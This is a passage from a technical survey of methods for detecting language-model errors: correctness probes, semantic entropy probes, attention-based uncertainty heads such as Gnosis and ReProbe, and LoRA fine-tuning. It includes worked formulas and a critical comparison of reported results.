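where $\hat p_i$ is the predicted chance of success, $\hat c_i$ is the average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a model with a 75% chance and a cost of 0.1 beats one with a 95% chance and a cost of 1, by 0.70 to 0.45. If the cheap model's chance drops to 30%, the expensive one wins. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this rule matched the 92% accuracy of the best option at about 70% lower cost.

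*HARISSA* uses one probe on the question to skip models that are likely to fail, and another on the finished answer to determine whether to deliver it. With four sizes of Qwen 3.5 to choose from, the system answered 81.8% of medical exam questions correctly. Two methods that always start with the smallest model reached about 69.5% in nearly the same time per question.

A question-only score can't help choose between several answers to the same question, because it gives them all the same score. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten get a score of 1. One answer to the second question is right, and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question.

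A weighted vote has the same problem. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that gives more weight to answers with higher confidence. If four of five answers agree on a mistake and every answer has a weight of 0.9, the mistake wins by 3.6 to 0.9, just as it would have won an unweighted vote by four to one.

Zhou and colleagues found that token probabilities also distinguish easy questions from hard ones better than they distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. This held for all five reasoning models they tested and all four scores they computed from the probabilities. Information about the question's difficulty appeared early in a response, while the weaker information about the answer's correctness was mostly near the end. They therefore used early scores to decide how many answers to sample and late scores to weight the votes. This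 method averaged 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for an unweighted vote over 256 answers, and generated 82% fewer tokens.

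## Semantic entropy probes

Training a correctness probe requires questions with known answers. Semantic entropy, the variation in meaning among a model's repeated answers to a question, can be measured without known answers, but sampling ten answers to every question a user asks takes a lot of compute. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) proposed training a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's hidden state for a single answer.

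### Ten answers, three meanings

To compute semantic entropy, sample $N$ answers and sort them into groups that mean the same. If group $k$ contains $n_k$ answers, then

$$p_k = \frac{n_k}{N}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The group probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed.

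The formula in Kossen and colleagues' paper divides by the number of groups instead of the number of samples, and *ShED-HD* (2025) repeats the same formula. This must be a misprint, since the three probabilities in the example would then add up to 10/3 instead of 1.

Two answers belong in the same group if an entailment model classifies each as following from the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), from OATML, the Oxford group behind the method, describes a case where this grouping failed. Some answers to a question gave a full date and others only the year, and the method put them in separate groups and rated the model as uncertain. A question with many right answers, such as a request for any composite number, also produces high semantic entropy even when every answer is correct.

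### Training the probe

Kossen and colleagues train the probe in four steps:

1. Put a question to the model, generate one answer with greedy decoding, and store the hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1, group them by meaning and compute the semantic entropy.
3. After doing this for every training question, choose a threshold $\gamma$ that divides the entropies into low and high.
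4. Train a logistic regression to predict from the stored hidden state whether the question's entropy is high.

The threshold is the one that leaves the least variation within the two groups:

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_\gamma \sum_{H_j < \gamma} (H_j - \bar H_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_j \ge \gamma} (H_j - \bar H_{\text{high}})^2$$

For example, five questions might have entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.8, 1.6 and 1.8. A threshold between 0.8 and 1.6 gives a sum of squared differences from the mean on each side of about 0.35, while one between 0.3 and 0.8 gives about 0.6. The first sum is smaller, so the question with entropy 0.8, whose answers form groups of 7, 2 and 1, gets the label "low".

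Turning semantic entropy into a yes-or-no label discards information, but it makes the probe directly comparable with a correctness probe. Kossen and colleagues also tried soft labels, which pass the entropy through a sigmoid centred on the threshold so that a question near the threshold gets a label near 0.5. Early results showed no improvement. Splitting the questions into equal halves worked slightly worse than using the threshold above.

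With 2,000 training questions, the number used for short answers, the procedure generates 22,000 answers and then compares the meanings of the sampled ones. It does this only once. For a new question, the model writes only the answer it would have written anyway. Since no step uses an answer key, the training questions could come from any source, including another language model. However, the probe outputs the probability that semantic entropy is high, and converting this into the probability that the answer is wrong still requires some marked answers.

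### How well hidden states predict semantic entropy

Kossen and colleagues tested four models on short answers and two on full-sentence answers, using TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and the biomedical set BioASQ. They read the hidden state at the last token of either the question or the answer.

The probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 at the end of a short answer, and later layers did better. Scores were only slightly lower at the end of the question. This is expected because a question's semantic entropy is the same whichever answer the model writes. Some of the highest scores came from Llama-2-7B on BioASQ, where a probe can do well just by recognising yes-or-no questions, whose answers can have few different meanings.

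The researchers also tested whether the probe tracks the model's uncertainty or only some fixed property of the question. TriviaQA comes with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers normally leave these passages out of the prompt. Adding the passage before the question raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, although its training data included no prompts with passages.

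This rules out a probe that responds only to the question's wording, but the probe could still be responding to the presence of any passage, because Kossen and colleagues report no control with irrelevant passages. The 26% is also hard to reconcile with the 64.8% accuracy that the same paper lists for this model on TriviaQA, though the test may have used a different prompt.

### Detecting wrong answers

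Kossen and colleagues then used the probes to detect wrong answers and compared them with correctness probes trained on the same number of examples. The table gives the semantic entropy probe's AUROC minus the correctness probe's, with AUROC measured from 0 to 100.

| Answers | Tested on the training dataset | Tested on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Short, four models | −0.5 to +2.8 | +7.7 to +10.5 |
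| Long, two models | −2.0 and −1.9 | +2.2 and +6.2 |

The two kinds of probe performed about equally well on the dataset they were trained on, which is a good result for the semantic entropy probe because it uses no correctness labels. On other datasets, the semantic entropy probe did better for every model. It still did worse than full semantic entropy.

The paper describes the second test in two conflicting ways. Two figure captions say that the researchers trained each probe on all datasets except the one used for testing. The main text says that they trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other three, and the appendix confirms this for the tables and bar charts. The "unseen tasks" are therefore other sets of factual questions, and each probe learned from only one set.

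Two later papers from another Oxford group compare the same methods on newer models. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, tested seven models. Both studies used the model's internal state at the last token of the question, marked the answers with an LLM judge, and trained and tested on the same dataset. The figures are average AUROCs.

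| Test set | Models | Semantic entropy, sampled | Semantic entropy probe | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 4 | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ | 4 | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA | 4 | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |
| TriviaQA | 7 | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.771 |
| MMLU, open-ended | 7 | 0.663 | 0.628 | 0.679 |

The correctness probe scores higher on every set except BioASQ, where the two probes score the same. The four-model figures are rough, because each test set had only about 150 questions and the uncertainty on a single model's score was mostly 0.03 to 0.06. Still, someone who has marked answers from the task at hand has little reason to choose the semantic entropy probe. The arguments for that probe are that it needs no answer key and transfers better.

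### Two explanations for the better transfer

Kossen and colleagues' first explanation is that semantic entropy is a property of the model, whereas correctness labels come from outside the model and contain errors. Entropy should therefore be easier to predict from hidden states. On the training dataset, probes did predict entropy with a higher AUROC than correctness. But being easier to predict does not necessarily make entropy a good guide to errors, and the later comparisons, which used labels from a judge, mostly favoured the correctness probe.

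Noisy labels may still explain part of the result. Kossen and colleagues graded short answers by word overlap with the reference and long answers with GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Llama-2-70B is the only model they tested both ways. Its semantic entropy probe beat its correctness probe by 7.9 points on short answers and only 2.2 on long ones, which would make sense if better labels helped the correctness probe. But the answers also differed in length, and Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* that semantic entropy itself works less well on longer one-sentence answers, partly because it ignores how similar the groups of answers are to one another.

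Two studies that varied the labels provide more direct evidence. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, trained correctness probes for Qwen3-8B on labels from ROUGE, an entailment-based score called AlignScore, and an LLM judge. The judge's labels consistently gave the highest AUROC. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found that on long answers, using a judge instead of AlignScore for both training and testing made transfer look substantially better. Poor labels therefore do limit the performance of correctness probes, but better marking would also help, without changing what the probes are trained to predict.

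The second explanation is that a correctness probe learns features specific to its training dataset, such as a subject the model does badly on. Stacey and colleagues' results support this. When they trained and tested linear probes on each dataset separately, the probes still worked, so the hidden states still contained information about correctness. But the relationship between the hidden states and correctness changed from one dataset to another.

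The number of training datasets also mattered. Stacey and colleagues kept the amount of training data constant and scored probes by the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a SAPLMA probe at the middle layer scored 0.63 when trained on the test dataset, 0.46 when trained on a mixture of other datasets, and 0.26 when trained on a single other question-answering dataset. Kossen and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time, so their correctness probes were tested under much the same conditions as the probe that scored 0.26. Training on a mixture might have reduced the semantic entropy probe's lead.

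The choice of layer is a less likely cause. For Mistral-7B, the correctness probe used layers 12 to 16 of 32, and the semantic entropy probe used the last five. Stacey and colleagues found that middle layers transfer better than the final one, so that difference should have favoured the correctness probe.

This evidence concerns only the correctness probe, but the second explanation also requires the link between hidden states and semantic entropy to be more stable across datasets. Kossen and colleagues do not report a direct test of this, which would train a probe on one dataset and score its predictions of semantic entropy on another. A related result provides some indirect support. Phillips, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to predict how widely a model's answers spread in meaning, and its average AUROC for detecting errors fell by only 0.04 to 0.05 when they moved it between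 TriviaQA and MMLU. The second explanation has better support than the first, but only its claim about the correctness probe has been tested directly.

### Mistakes the model repeats

Like other agreement methods, semantic entropy misses mistakes that the model repeats. For the question that Mistral-7B-Instruct wrongly answered with Caerleon in 29 of 30 samples, semantic entropy was only 0.15 nats. A probe that predicted entropy perfectly would rate that answer as likely to be correct. More training data would not help, because entropy is a misleading label for repeated mistakes.

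How much this matters depends on the model. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues found that many of Qwen3-4B's answers to TriviaQA questions had a semantic entropy of almost exactly 0, including some wrong ones. The correctness probe's scores for these answers varied, and it often gave the wrong ones higher risk scores. For this model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.888, compared with 0.844 for sampled semantic entropy. For Llama-3.2-3B, semantic entropy did better, with an AUROC of 0.884 compared with 0.813 for the probe.

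They then combined the two kinds of score with a second logistic regression. Adding the correctness probe to the semantic entropy probe raised the AUROC in 9 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the TriviaQA average rose from 0.745 to 0.82. Most of that gain comes from the correctness probe, which scored 0.80 on its own. Adding the correctness probe to sampled semantic entropy helped in only 5 of the 12, possibly because the researchers fitted the second regression on the same questions as the probe. A probe looks more reliable on its training questions than on new ones, so the regression may have given the correctness probe too much weight.

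The combination was more useful when a system has to keep its error rate low by declining risky questions. With Ministral-8B on BioASQ, a system using the entropy-based scores had to decline nearly every question to get the error rate among the answers it gave down to 15%. Scores that included the correctness probe came closer to strict error-rate targets.

A predictor trained without correctness labels may still partly avoid the problem. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, but the predictor can give the question a higher score if its hidden state resembles those of questions on which the model's answers vary. Phillips, Wu and colleagues suggest this as one reason why their network sometimes detected errors better than the sampled spread it was trained to predict. On TriviaQA, the network had the higher AUROC for four of seven models.

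### Other targets

Like other question-level scores, semantic entropy can't help choose among answers to the same question. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) trains a regression to predict a target that can, the share of samples that have the same meaning as a particular piece of text. In the example with groups of 7, 2 and 1, the targets would be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The paper's purpose is to speed up text generation rather than detect errors, and a repeated mistake would still get a high value.

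Phillips, Wu and colleagues predict the whole distribution of meanings. For each training question, they sample 32 answers and convert each one into a vector that represents its meaning. A small network then learns to predict, from the hidden state at the end of the question, where those vectors will fall. It describes the prediction $q$ as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, and measures their spread by

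$$H_2 = -\log \int q(\mathbf{z})^2 \, d\mathbf{z}$$

This is low when the clusters are tight and close together. Training needs no entailment model and no correctness labels. The network detected errors less well than a semantic entropy probe, with an average AUROC of 0.708 on TriviaQA compared with 0.759. The network can also score a specific answer by how probable the answer's vector is. That score separated real answers from answers to unrelated questions very well (0.90 to 0.99) but barely separated right answers from wrong ones (0.52 to 0.62).

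Other researchers use the original probes or their labels for new purposes. *KA2L* (2026) trains a classifier on thresholded semantic entropy to sort questions into known and unknown, as part of choosing what to train a model on next. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) applies similar labels to a model that answers after reading web search results. *SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) uses a probe on models that retrieve documents before answering. The probe reads the hidden state before and after each feed-forward step, and a large change between the two readings suggests that the model is relying on facts stored in its weights. Wang reports that a detector built partly on this measure was 3% to 10% more accurate than the earlier method it modifies.

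### Getting the target from fewer samples

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the count-based formula tends to underestimate entropy. For example, if a model's answers were spread evenly over 20 meanings, the true entropy would be 3.00 nats, but the formula could give at most 2.30 from ten samples.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use a Bayesian estimate instead. In its simplest form, it assumes that $K$ meanings are possible and adds a small constant $\alpha$ to each count, including the counts of meanings that have not appeared. The expected entropy is then

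$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \psi(N + K\alpha + 1) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k + \alpha}{N + K\alpha}\,\psi(n_k + \alpha + 1)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. With $K = 3$ and $\alpha = 1$, groups of 7, 2 and 1 give 0.85 nats instead of 0.80. Ten identical answers give 0.47 instead of 0, since ten samples can't rule out that the model sometimes answers differently.

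The full method also uses the probability the model gave to each sampled text. If the model gave the text "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the meaning "Paris" has a probability of at least 0.9, which brings the estimate back down. The method treats the number of possible meanings as unknown and takes more samples for questions where the estimate is imprecise. It matched standard semantic entropy at detecting errors with 59% as many samples.

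Ciosek and colleagues note that their estimator could be combined with semantic entropy probes. At the same rate, labelling 2,000 questions would take about 12,000 samples instead of 20,000. It is less clear whether the probes would also become more accurate, because they learn to predict only whether entropy is above a threshold, and a better estimate changes the label only for questions whose entropy is near that threshold.

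## Uncertainty heads attached to a frozen model

A linear probe usually reads one hidden state, but the signs of an error may be spread across several tokens and layers. An uncertainty head is a larger trained module that can combine these signs. Its inputs may include the hidden states of a whole response, the probabilities of alternative tokens, and the model's attention weights on earlier tokens. The head only reads the model's internal states, so adding it doesn't change what the model writes, whereas fine-tuning the model to predict its own errors can.

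### Features from attention and from every layer

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which are different from uncertainty heads. At every position, an attention head gives a weight to each token so far, and the weights add up to 1. Llama 2 7B has 32 attention heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all.

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, used these weights to detect passages that depart from a document in the prompt. They suspected that a model makes more such errors when it attends to its own recent words instead of the document. For each attention head, they compute the average weight per token on the context, $A_{\text{context}}$, and on the response so far, $A_{\text{new}}$, and take the ratio

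$$\text{LR} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

*LEMON* (2026) specifies that the weights come from the position just before the token in question, because the model predicts the token from that position. Suppose an attention head puts 80% of its weight on a 400-token document and 20% on the 100 tokens written so far. The average weight per token is 0.002 for each, so the ratio, which is the document's average divided by the sum of the two averages, is 0.5. If the document's share falls to 40%, the ratio falls to 0.14.

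A logistic regression takes all 1,024 ratios, averaged over a passage, as its input. Chuang and colleagues compared it with a probe on the hidden state at layer 28, using summaries and answers to questions that GPT-4o had labeled. When they cut the text into eight-token windows, the hidden-state probe had a higher AUROC on the task it was trained on (0.95 to 0.97, against 0.85 to 0.87 for the ratios), but the ratios had a higher AUROC on the other task (0.66, against 0.58 to 0.59). When they took the passage boundaries from GPT-4o's labels, neither method was consistently better on the task it wasn't trained on.

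*LLM Factoscope* (2023) also uses information from many layers. It converts the hidden state at every layer into scores that rank the possible next tokens. Its features include the scores of the top tokens, the similarity between the top tokens of neighbouring layers, and 1 divided by the rank of the token the model wrote. If "Hartford" were a single token that ranked 50th at one layer, 4th at a later one and 1st at the final layer, the last feature would be 0.02, 0.25 and 1 at those layers.

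### A head that judges single claims

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, built an uncertainty head for longer texts such as biographies. Another language model first splits the text into claims that each state one fact, such as that a singer won 20 Grammy Awards. For each claim, the head then works as follows:

1. For every token, collect the attention weights on the few tokens just before it, from every attention head and layer. Add the logarithms of the highest next-token probabilities. With a window of two tokens, Mistral 7B supplies 2,048 attention weights per token.
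2. Reduce these features to 768 numbers with a small network.
3. Add one of two learned vectors, depending on whether the token belongs to the claim.
4. Pass all the tokens through a transformer with two layers, so that each token's vector can draw on the others.
5. Average the vectors of the claim's tokens, and let a two-layer classifier turn the average into a probability that the claim is false.

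If $F_i$ stands for the features of token $i$ and $m_i$ for the vector that marks the claim, the head computes

$$g_1,\dots,g_T = \text{Transformer}\big(\text{Reduce}(F_1)+m_1,\;\dots,\;\text{Reduce}(F_T)+m_T\big)$$

$$U(c) = \text{Classifier}\Big(\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i \in c} g_i\Big)$$

The marker lets the head read the whole response while judging two claims in the same sentence separately.

Windows of one to five tokens worked best, so most of the useful signal did not come from attention to the prompt. The attention weight on the previous token correlated most strongly with errors, though only in a minority of attention heads. Shelmanov and colleagues suggest that attention reflects how much each step of the text depends on earlier steps. The correlation could also come from the type of token. For example, the later digits of a year may attend strongly to the earlier ones, and years may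 be wrong more often than other words.

The head has about 10 million parameters and adds 4.9% to generation time, almost the same as the 4.7% for SAPLMA, the small network that reads hidden states. Neither figure includes the time spent splitting the text into claims.

For training data, Shelmanov and colleagues had Mistral 7B write biographies for 3,300 prompts about fairly famous people. They avoided planted errors, which may differ from the ones a model makes by itself. GPT-4o split the biographies into 57,671 claims and labelled each one supported, unsupported or, if it was too general to check, unknown. It wrote out its reasoning before giving a one-word verdict, which worked much better than giving the verdict directly. Labelling cost about $100 per model. GPT-4o apparently relied on its own memory, whereas Obeso and colleagues had Claude search the web. GPT-4o also labelled the test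 claims, so the scores measure agreement with its labels.

The table gives the PR-AUC for detecting Mistral 7B's false claims. All the trained methods learned only from biographies. CCP, the best untrained method on biographies, uses token probabilities.

| Topic | Guessing | CCP | SAPLMA | Factoscope features | Lookback Lens | UQ head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
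| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The UQ head scores highest on every topic except landmarks. Its scores drop outside biographies, but Mistral also made fewer errors there, which lowers PR-AUC for any method. The head's 0.47 on films is nearly five times the guessing level, while its 0.66 on biographies is little more than twice. But it covers 52% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score on biographies, compared with 41% on films and 25% on landmarks. The head probably does perform worse on new topics, but we can't tell how much worse from PR-AUC.

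An uncertainty head for Gemma 2 9B, trained only on English biographies, also worked in other languages. It scored 0.54 on Chinese biographies and 0.44 on German ones, compared with 0.23 and 0.15 for guessing.

### Attention against hidden states

Shelmanov and colleagues trained the same kind of head on different features and compared the results on validation biographies:

| Features | PR-AUC |
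|---|---|
| Hidden states only | 0.582 |
| Factoscope features | 0.588 |
| Attention, probabilities and hidden states | 0.589 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.609 |
| Attention and probabilities | 0.642 |

Adding hidden states to the best set of features lowered the score by 0.053. Heads that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while heads that used attention could train for ten passes without overfitting. With more data or stronger regularisation, the ranking of the two might change, so the lower score doesn't mean that hidden states contain less information about errors.

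Training on more topics barely helped. When the researchers added every topic except the one they were testing to the training set, no score rose by more than 0.02. But the extra data came to only 700 texts, compared with 3,300 biographies, so this result is weak evidence against the benefit that Stacey and colleagues found from mixing datasets.

### Gnosis

Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built a head called Gnosis that judges a whole response. For a sequence of 12,000 tokens, each attention head produces a table of 12,000 by 12,000 weights, or 144 million numbers. Gnosis compresses the internal states to a fixed size in two parallel parts:

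- It pools the final layer's hidden states into 192 positions, so in a sequence of 12,000 tokens each position covers about 63. Small networks then look for local and long-range patterns and combine the positions into one vector.
- It shrinks each attention table to 256 by 256, using one layer in five. A small image-recognition network and a set of fixed statistics summarise each table. One statistic is the share of weight near the diagonal, which is high when tokens mostly attend to their neighbours. Further networks combine these summaries into a second vector.

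A final classifier turns the two vectors into a probability that the answer is correct. The whole head has about 5 million parameters.

Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate head for each model, from Qwen3 1.7B to GPT-OSS-20B. They used about 14,000 mathematics problems, with two responses to each, and 40,000 TriviaQA questions. They labeled each response by comparing its final answer with the reference, and dropped responses without a valid answer. Generating the data and training the head for GPT-OSS-20B took about 12 hours on two GPUs and cost $25.

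Gnosis was compared with three external judges. Two were Skywork reward models, 8-billion-parameter language models trained to score the quality of responses. The third was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model from 2025. The AUROC figures below are for TriviaQA.

| Model that answered | Gnosis | Better Skywork model | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
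| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Gemini beats Gnosis in one row here and in two more comparisons on GPT-OSS-20B, although the paper describes Gnosis as consistently better than the judges. On MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions, Gemini scores 0.78 and Gnosis 0.75. On competition mathematics, Gemini scores 0.92 and Gnosis 0.85, but something is wrong with Gemini's figures there. Its reported calibration implies a Brier score of about 0.52, which is too high for its reported ECE of 0.10.

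The comparison also gives Gnosis an advantage, because it was trained on labelled TriviaQA answers from the same model it evaluated, while the judges had no such training. On MMLU-Pro, which was not in its training data, Gnosis scored 0.80 to Gemini's 0.76 on answers from Qwen3 1.7B. The results show that Gnosis is a useful detector for its size, but without a baseline text classifier trained on the same labels, they don't show how much of its accuracy depends on internal states.

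Gnosis takes about 25 milliseconds per response, whether the limit is 12,000 or 24,000 tokens. A Skywork model takes 930 milliseconds at the lower limit. However, the computation needed to produce and shrink full attention tables grows with the square of the length in tokens, so the 25-millisecond figure probably excludes most of it.

A head trained on Qwen3 1.7B also worked on larger models in the same family without retraining. On Qwen3 4B Thinking, it scored 0.93 on mathematics, 0.86 on TriviaQA and 0.81 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.96, 0.89 and 0.82 for a head trained on that model. This is surprising because the larger model's hidden states have more entries, and the paper's description of the head does not explain how a head trained on the smaller model can read them. Heads transferred less well between models with different response styles, such as from one that reasons at length to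 one that answers directly.

### Checking one reasoning step at a time

When a model solves a problem in written steps, an error in one step can make the later steps wrong. A process reward model is a separate language model, often with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that reads the solution and scores each step. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a head of fewer than 10 million parameters.

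The design resembles the UQ head. A linear layer reduces each token's features, a one-layer transformer combines the tokens, and a classifier takes their average over the step as input. Ni and colleagues tested two sets of features, one with hidden states from every layer and one with attention to the previous five tokens plus the scores of the most likely next tokens.

For training, Qwen3-8B wrote three solutions to each of 10,800 mathematics problems, and either DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B itself labelled every step. Ni and colleagues call the second option self-supervised, but this option still needs an answer key because the labelling prompt contains the reference solution. DeepSeek-R1 labelled the test data. Its labels matched human labels on 95% of steps in a large mathematics set and on 87% to 99% in smaller checks on other tasks.

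The table gives the average PR-AUC for detecting Qwen3-8B's wrong steps. Both heads were trained on labels that Qwen3-8B itself produced. The times are for 500 solutions and exclude the time taken to generate them.

| Method | Mathematics | Planning and general questions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.129 | 0.368 | – |
| Best untrained method | 0.182 | 0.418 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.514 | 0.595 | 34 s |
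| Head on attention and token scores | 0.461 | 0.618 | – |
| Head on hidden states | 0.498 | 0.667 | 14 s |

The process reward model is slightly better on mathematics, and the hidden-state head is better on the tasks that neither was trained for. Hidden states also beat attention, the reverse of what Shelmanov and colleagues found. Ni and colleagues used about 32,000 training responses, roughly ten times as many as Shelmanov and colleagues, which may have reduced overfitting, but the difference in tasks could also explain the result. Varying the training questions also helped more than it did for the UQ head. With 2,000 questions in each set, the average PR-AUC was 0.507 for a diverse set and 0.461 for a homogeneous one.

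Training the head takes about 4 GPU-hours with hidden states as input and 32 with attention weights, because fast implementations of attention don't store those weights. The cost of the labels is unclear because the paper gives about $200 per model in two places and more than $2,000 in another.

Better detection of wrong steps improved final-answer accuracy only modestly. When Ni and colleagues used step scores to choose among 5 or 10 solutions by Qwen3-8B, the best version of the head reached an average accuracy of 62.8%. The best process reward models reached 61.5%, and a single solution reached 59.8%. Perfect selection would have reached 72.1%. For Qwen3-1.7B in its long-reasoning mode, the head reached 60.6%, the same as choosing by the model's token probabilities.

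Other researchers use step scores while the model is still generating its answer. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a predictor that reads the outputs of attention heads and guides the choice of the next step. In *Hidden States as Early Signals*, Liang, Huang and colleagues score steps from hidden states and stop weak solutions early to save computation.

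### How much the larger design contributes

These results seem to conflict with the mean-shift study, in which logistic regression beat more elaborate classifiers. That study used prepared answers with one label each and read the last token, where one vector may already hold much of the relevant information. Combining tokens can help a detector more when the text is a biography with many claims or a long solution with many steps. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* reports that linear models also improve on the usual probability baseline for multiple-choice questions, another task with one short answer.

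The heads differ from the simple probes in more than size. The UQ head, which beat SAPLMA by 0.12 on biographies, also used different features. Given only hidden states, it scored 0.582 on the validation biographies, while SAPLMA scored 0.54 on the test biographies. If the two sets are about equally hard, most of the lead came from the features.

Ghasemabadi and Niu's comparisons provide stronger evidence for using a larger head. On Qwen3 1.7B's mathematics answers, a small network that read an average of the final hidden states had an AUROC of 0.82. The hidden-state part of Gnosis, which reads the same layer, reached 0.92, and adding attention raised this to 0.95. On TriviaQA, adding attention made no difference, and Gnosis scored 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a network that read only the final answer token. But Orgad and colleagues got 0.83 to 0.86 on TriviaQA with logistic regression at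 a well-chosen token in other models, so the final-token baseline may be weaker than it needs to be.

When Ni and colleagues replaced their head with a linear probe on the same hidden states, average PR-AUC fell by 0.070 on mathematics and 0.157 on the other tasks. The probe was trained to label every token of a wrong step as wrong, including harmless ones. A transformer trained the same way also scored lower than the full head, by 0.055 on mathematics and 0.063 on the other tasks. Most of the head's advantage on mathematics therefore came from scoring each step as a whole, which a linear probe can also do if it is given the step's average hidden state. On the other tasks, the transformer itself seems to matter more, mainly because the linear probe did very badly on calendar scheduling. On general questions, the linear probe did slightly better than the full head.

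## Fine-tuning a model to predict its own errors

Fine-tuning uses the correctness labels to update the weights that produce the hidden states, whereas training only a probe or head leaves the language model frozen. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned a language model together with a value head to predict P(IK).

The log loss shows the difference. For a probe $p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$ and a correctness label $z$, the loss on one answer changes with the hidden state at the rate

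$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (p - z)\,w$$

Suppose a linear probe with weights $w$ and bias $b$ gives a wrong answer a score of 0.7. The correctness label $z$ is 0, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the hidden state is $(0.7 - z)w = 0.7w$. With a frozen model, training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. Fine-tuning also passes this gradient back through the layers and shifts each trainable weight slightly, so that similar answers would get lower scores. The model can learn new features that help to predict errors, but the same changes can alter what it writes.

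### Small matrices that can be switched off

Most of this work uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues keep each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and add the product of two thin matrices:

$$W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

Here $W_0$ is $d \times k$, $B$ is $d \times r$, and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small and $\alpha$ is a constant. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ with a rank of 8 have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins.

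Leaving out the second term restores the original model. A system can therefore generate the original model's exact answer with the added matrices (the adapter) switched off, then switch them on to score it. Scoring requires the model to process both the question and the answer a second time, because the adapter changes the hidden states.

### A thousand graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compared three estimators on six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B:

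- Probe: a small neural network that reads the frozen model's last layer after the question and answer.
- LoRA: the same network, trained together with an adapter of rank 8.
- LoRA + Prompt: an adapter trained while the model answers a multiple-choice question about whether its answer is correct. The estimate is the probability of the "yes" option.

The training data consisted of about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, with the models' own answers marked right or wrong. The tests used MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, both in its usual multiple-choice form and as open-ended questions without the options. GPT-3.5 Turbo marked the open-ended answers. In a check on five subjects, its estimate of a model's accuracy differed from the human estimate by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 16.8 for string matching.

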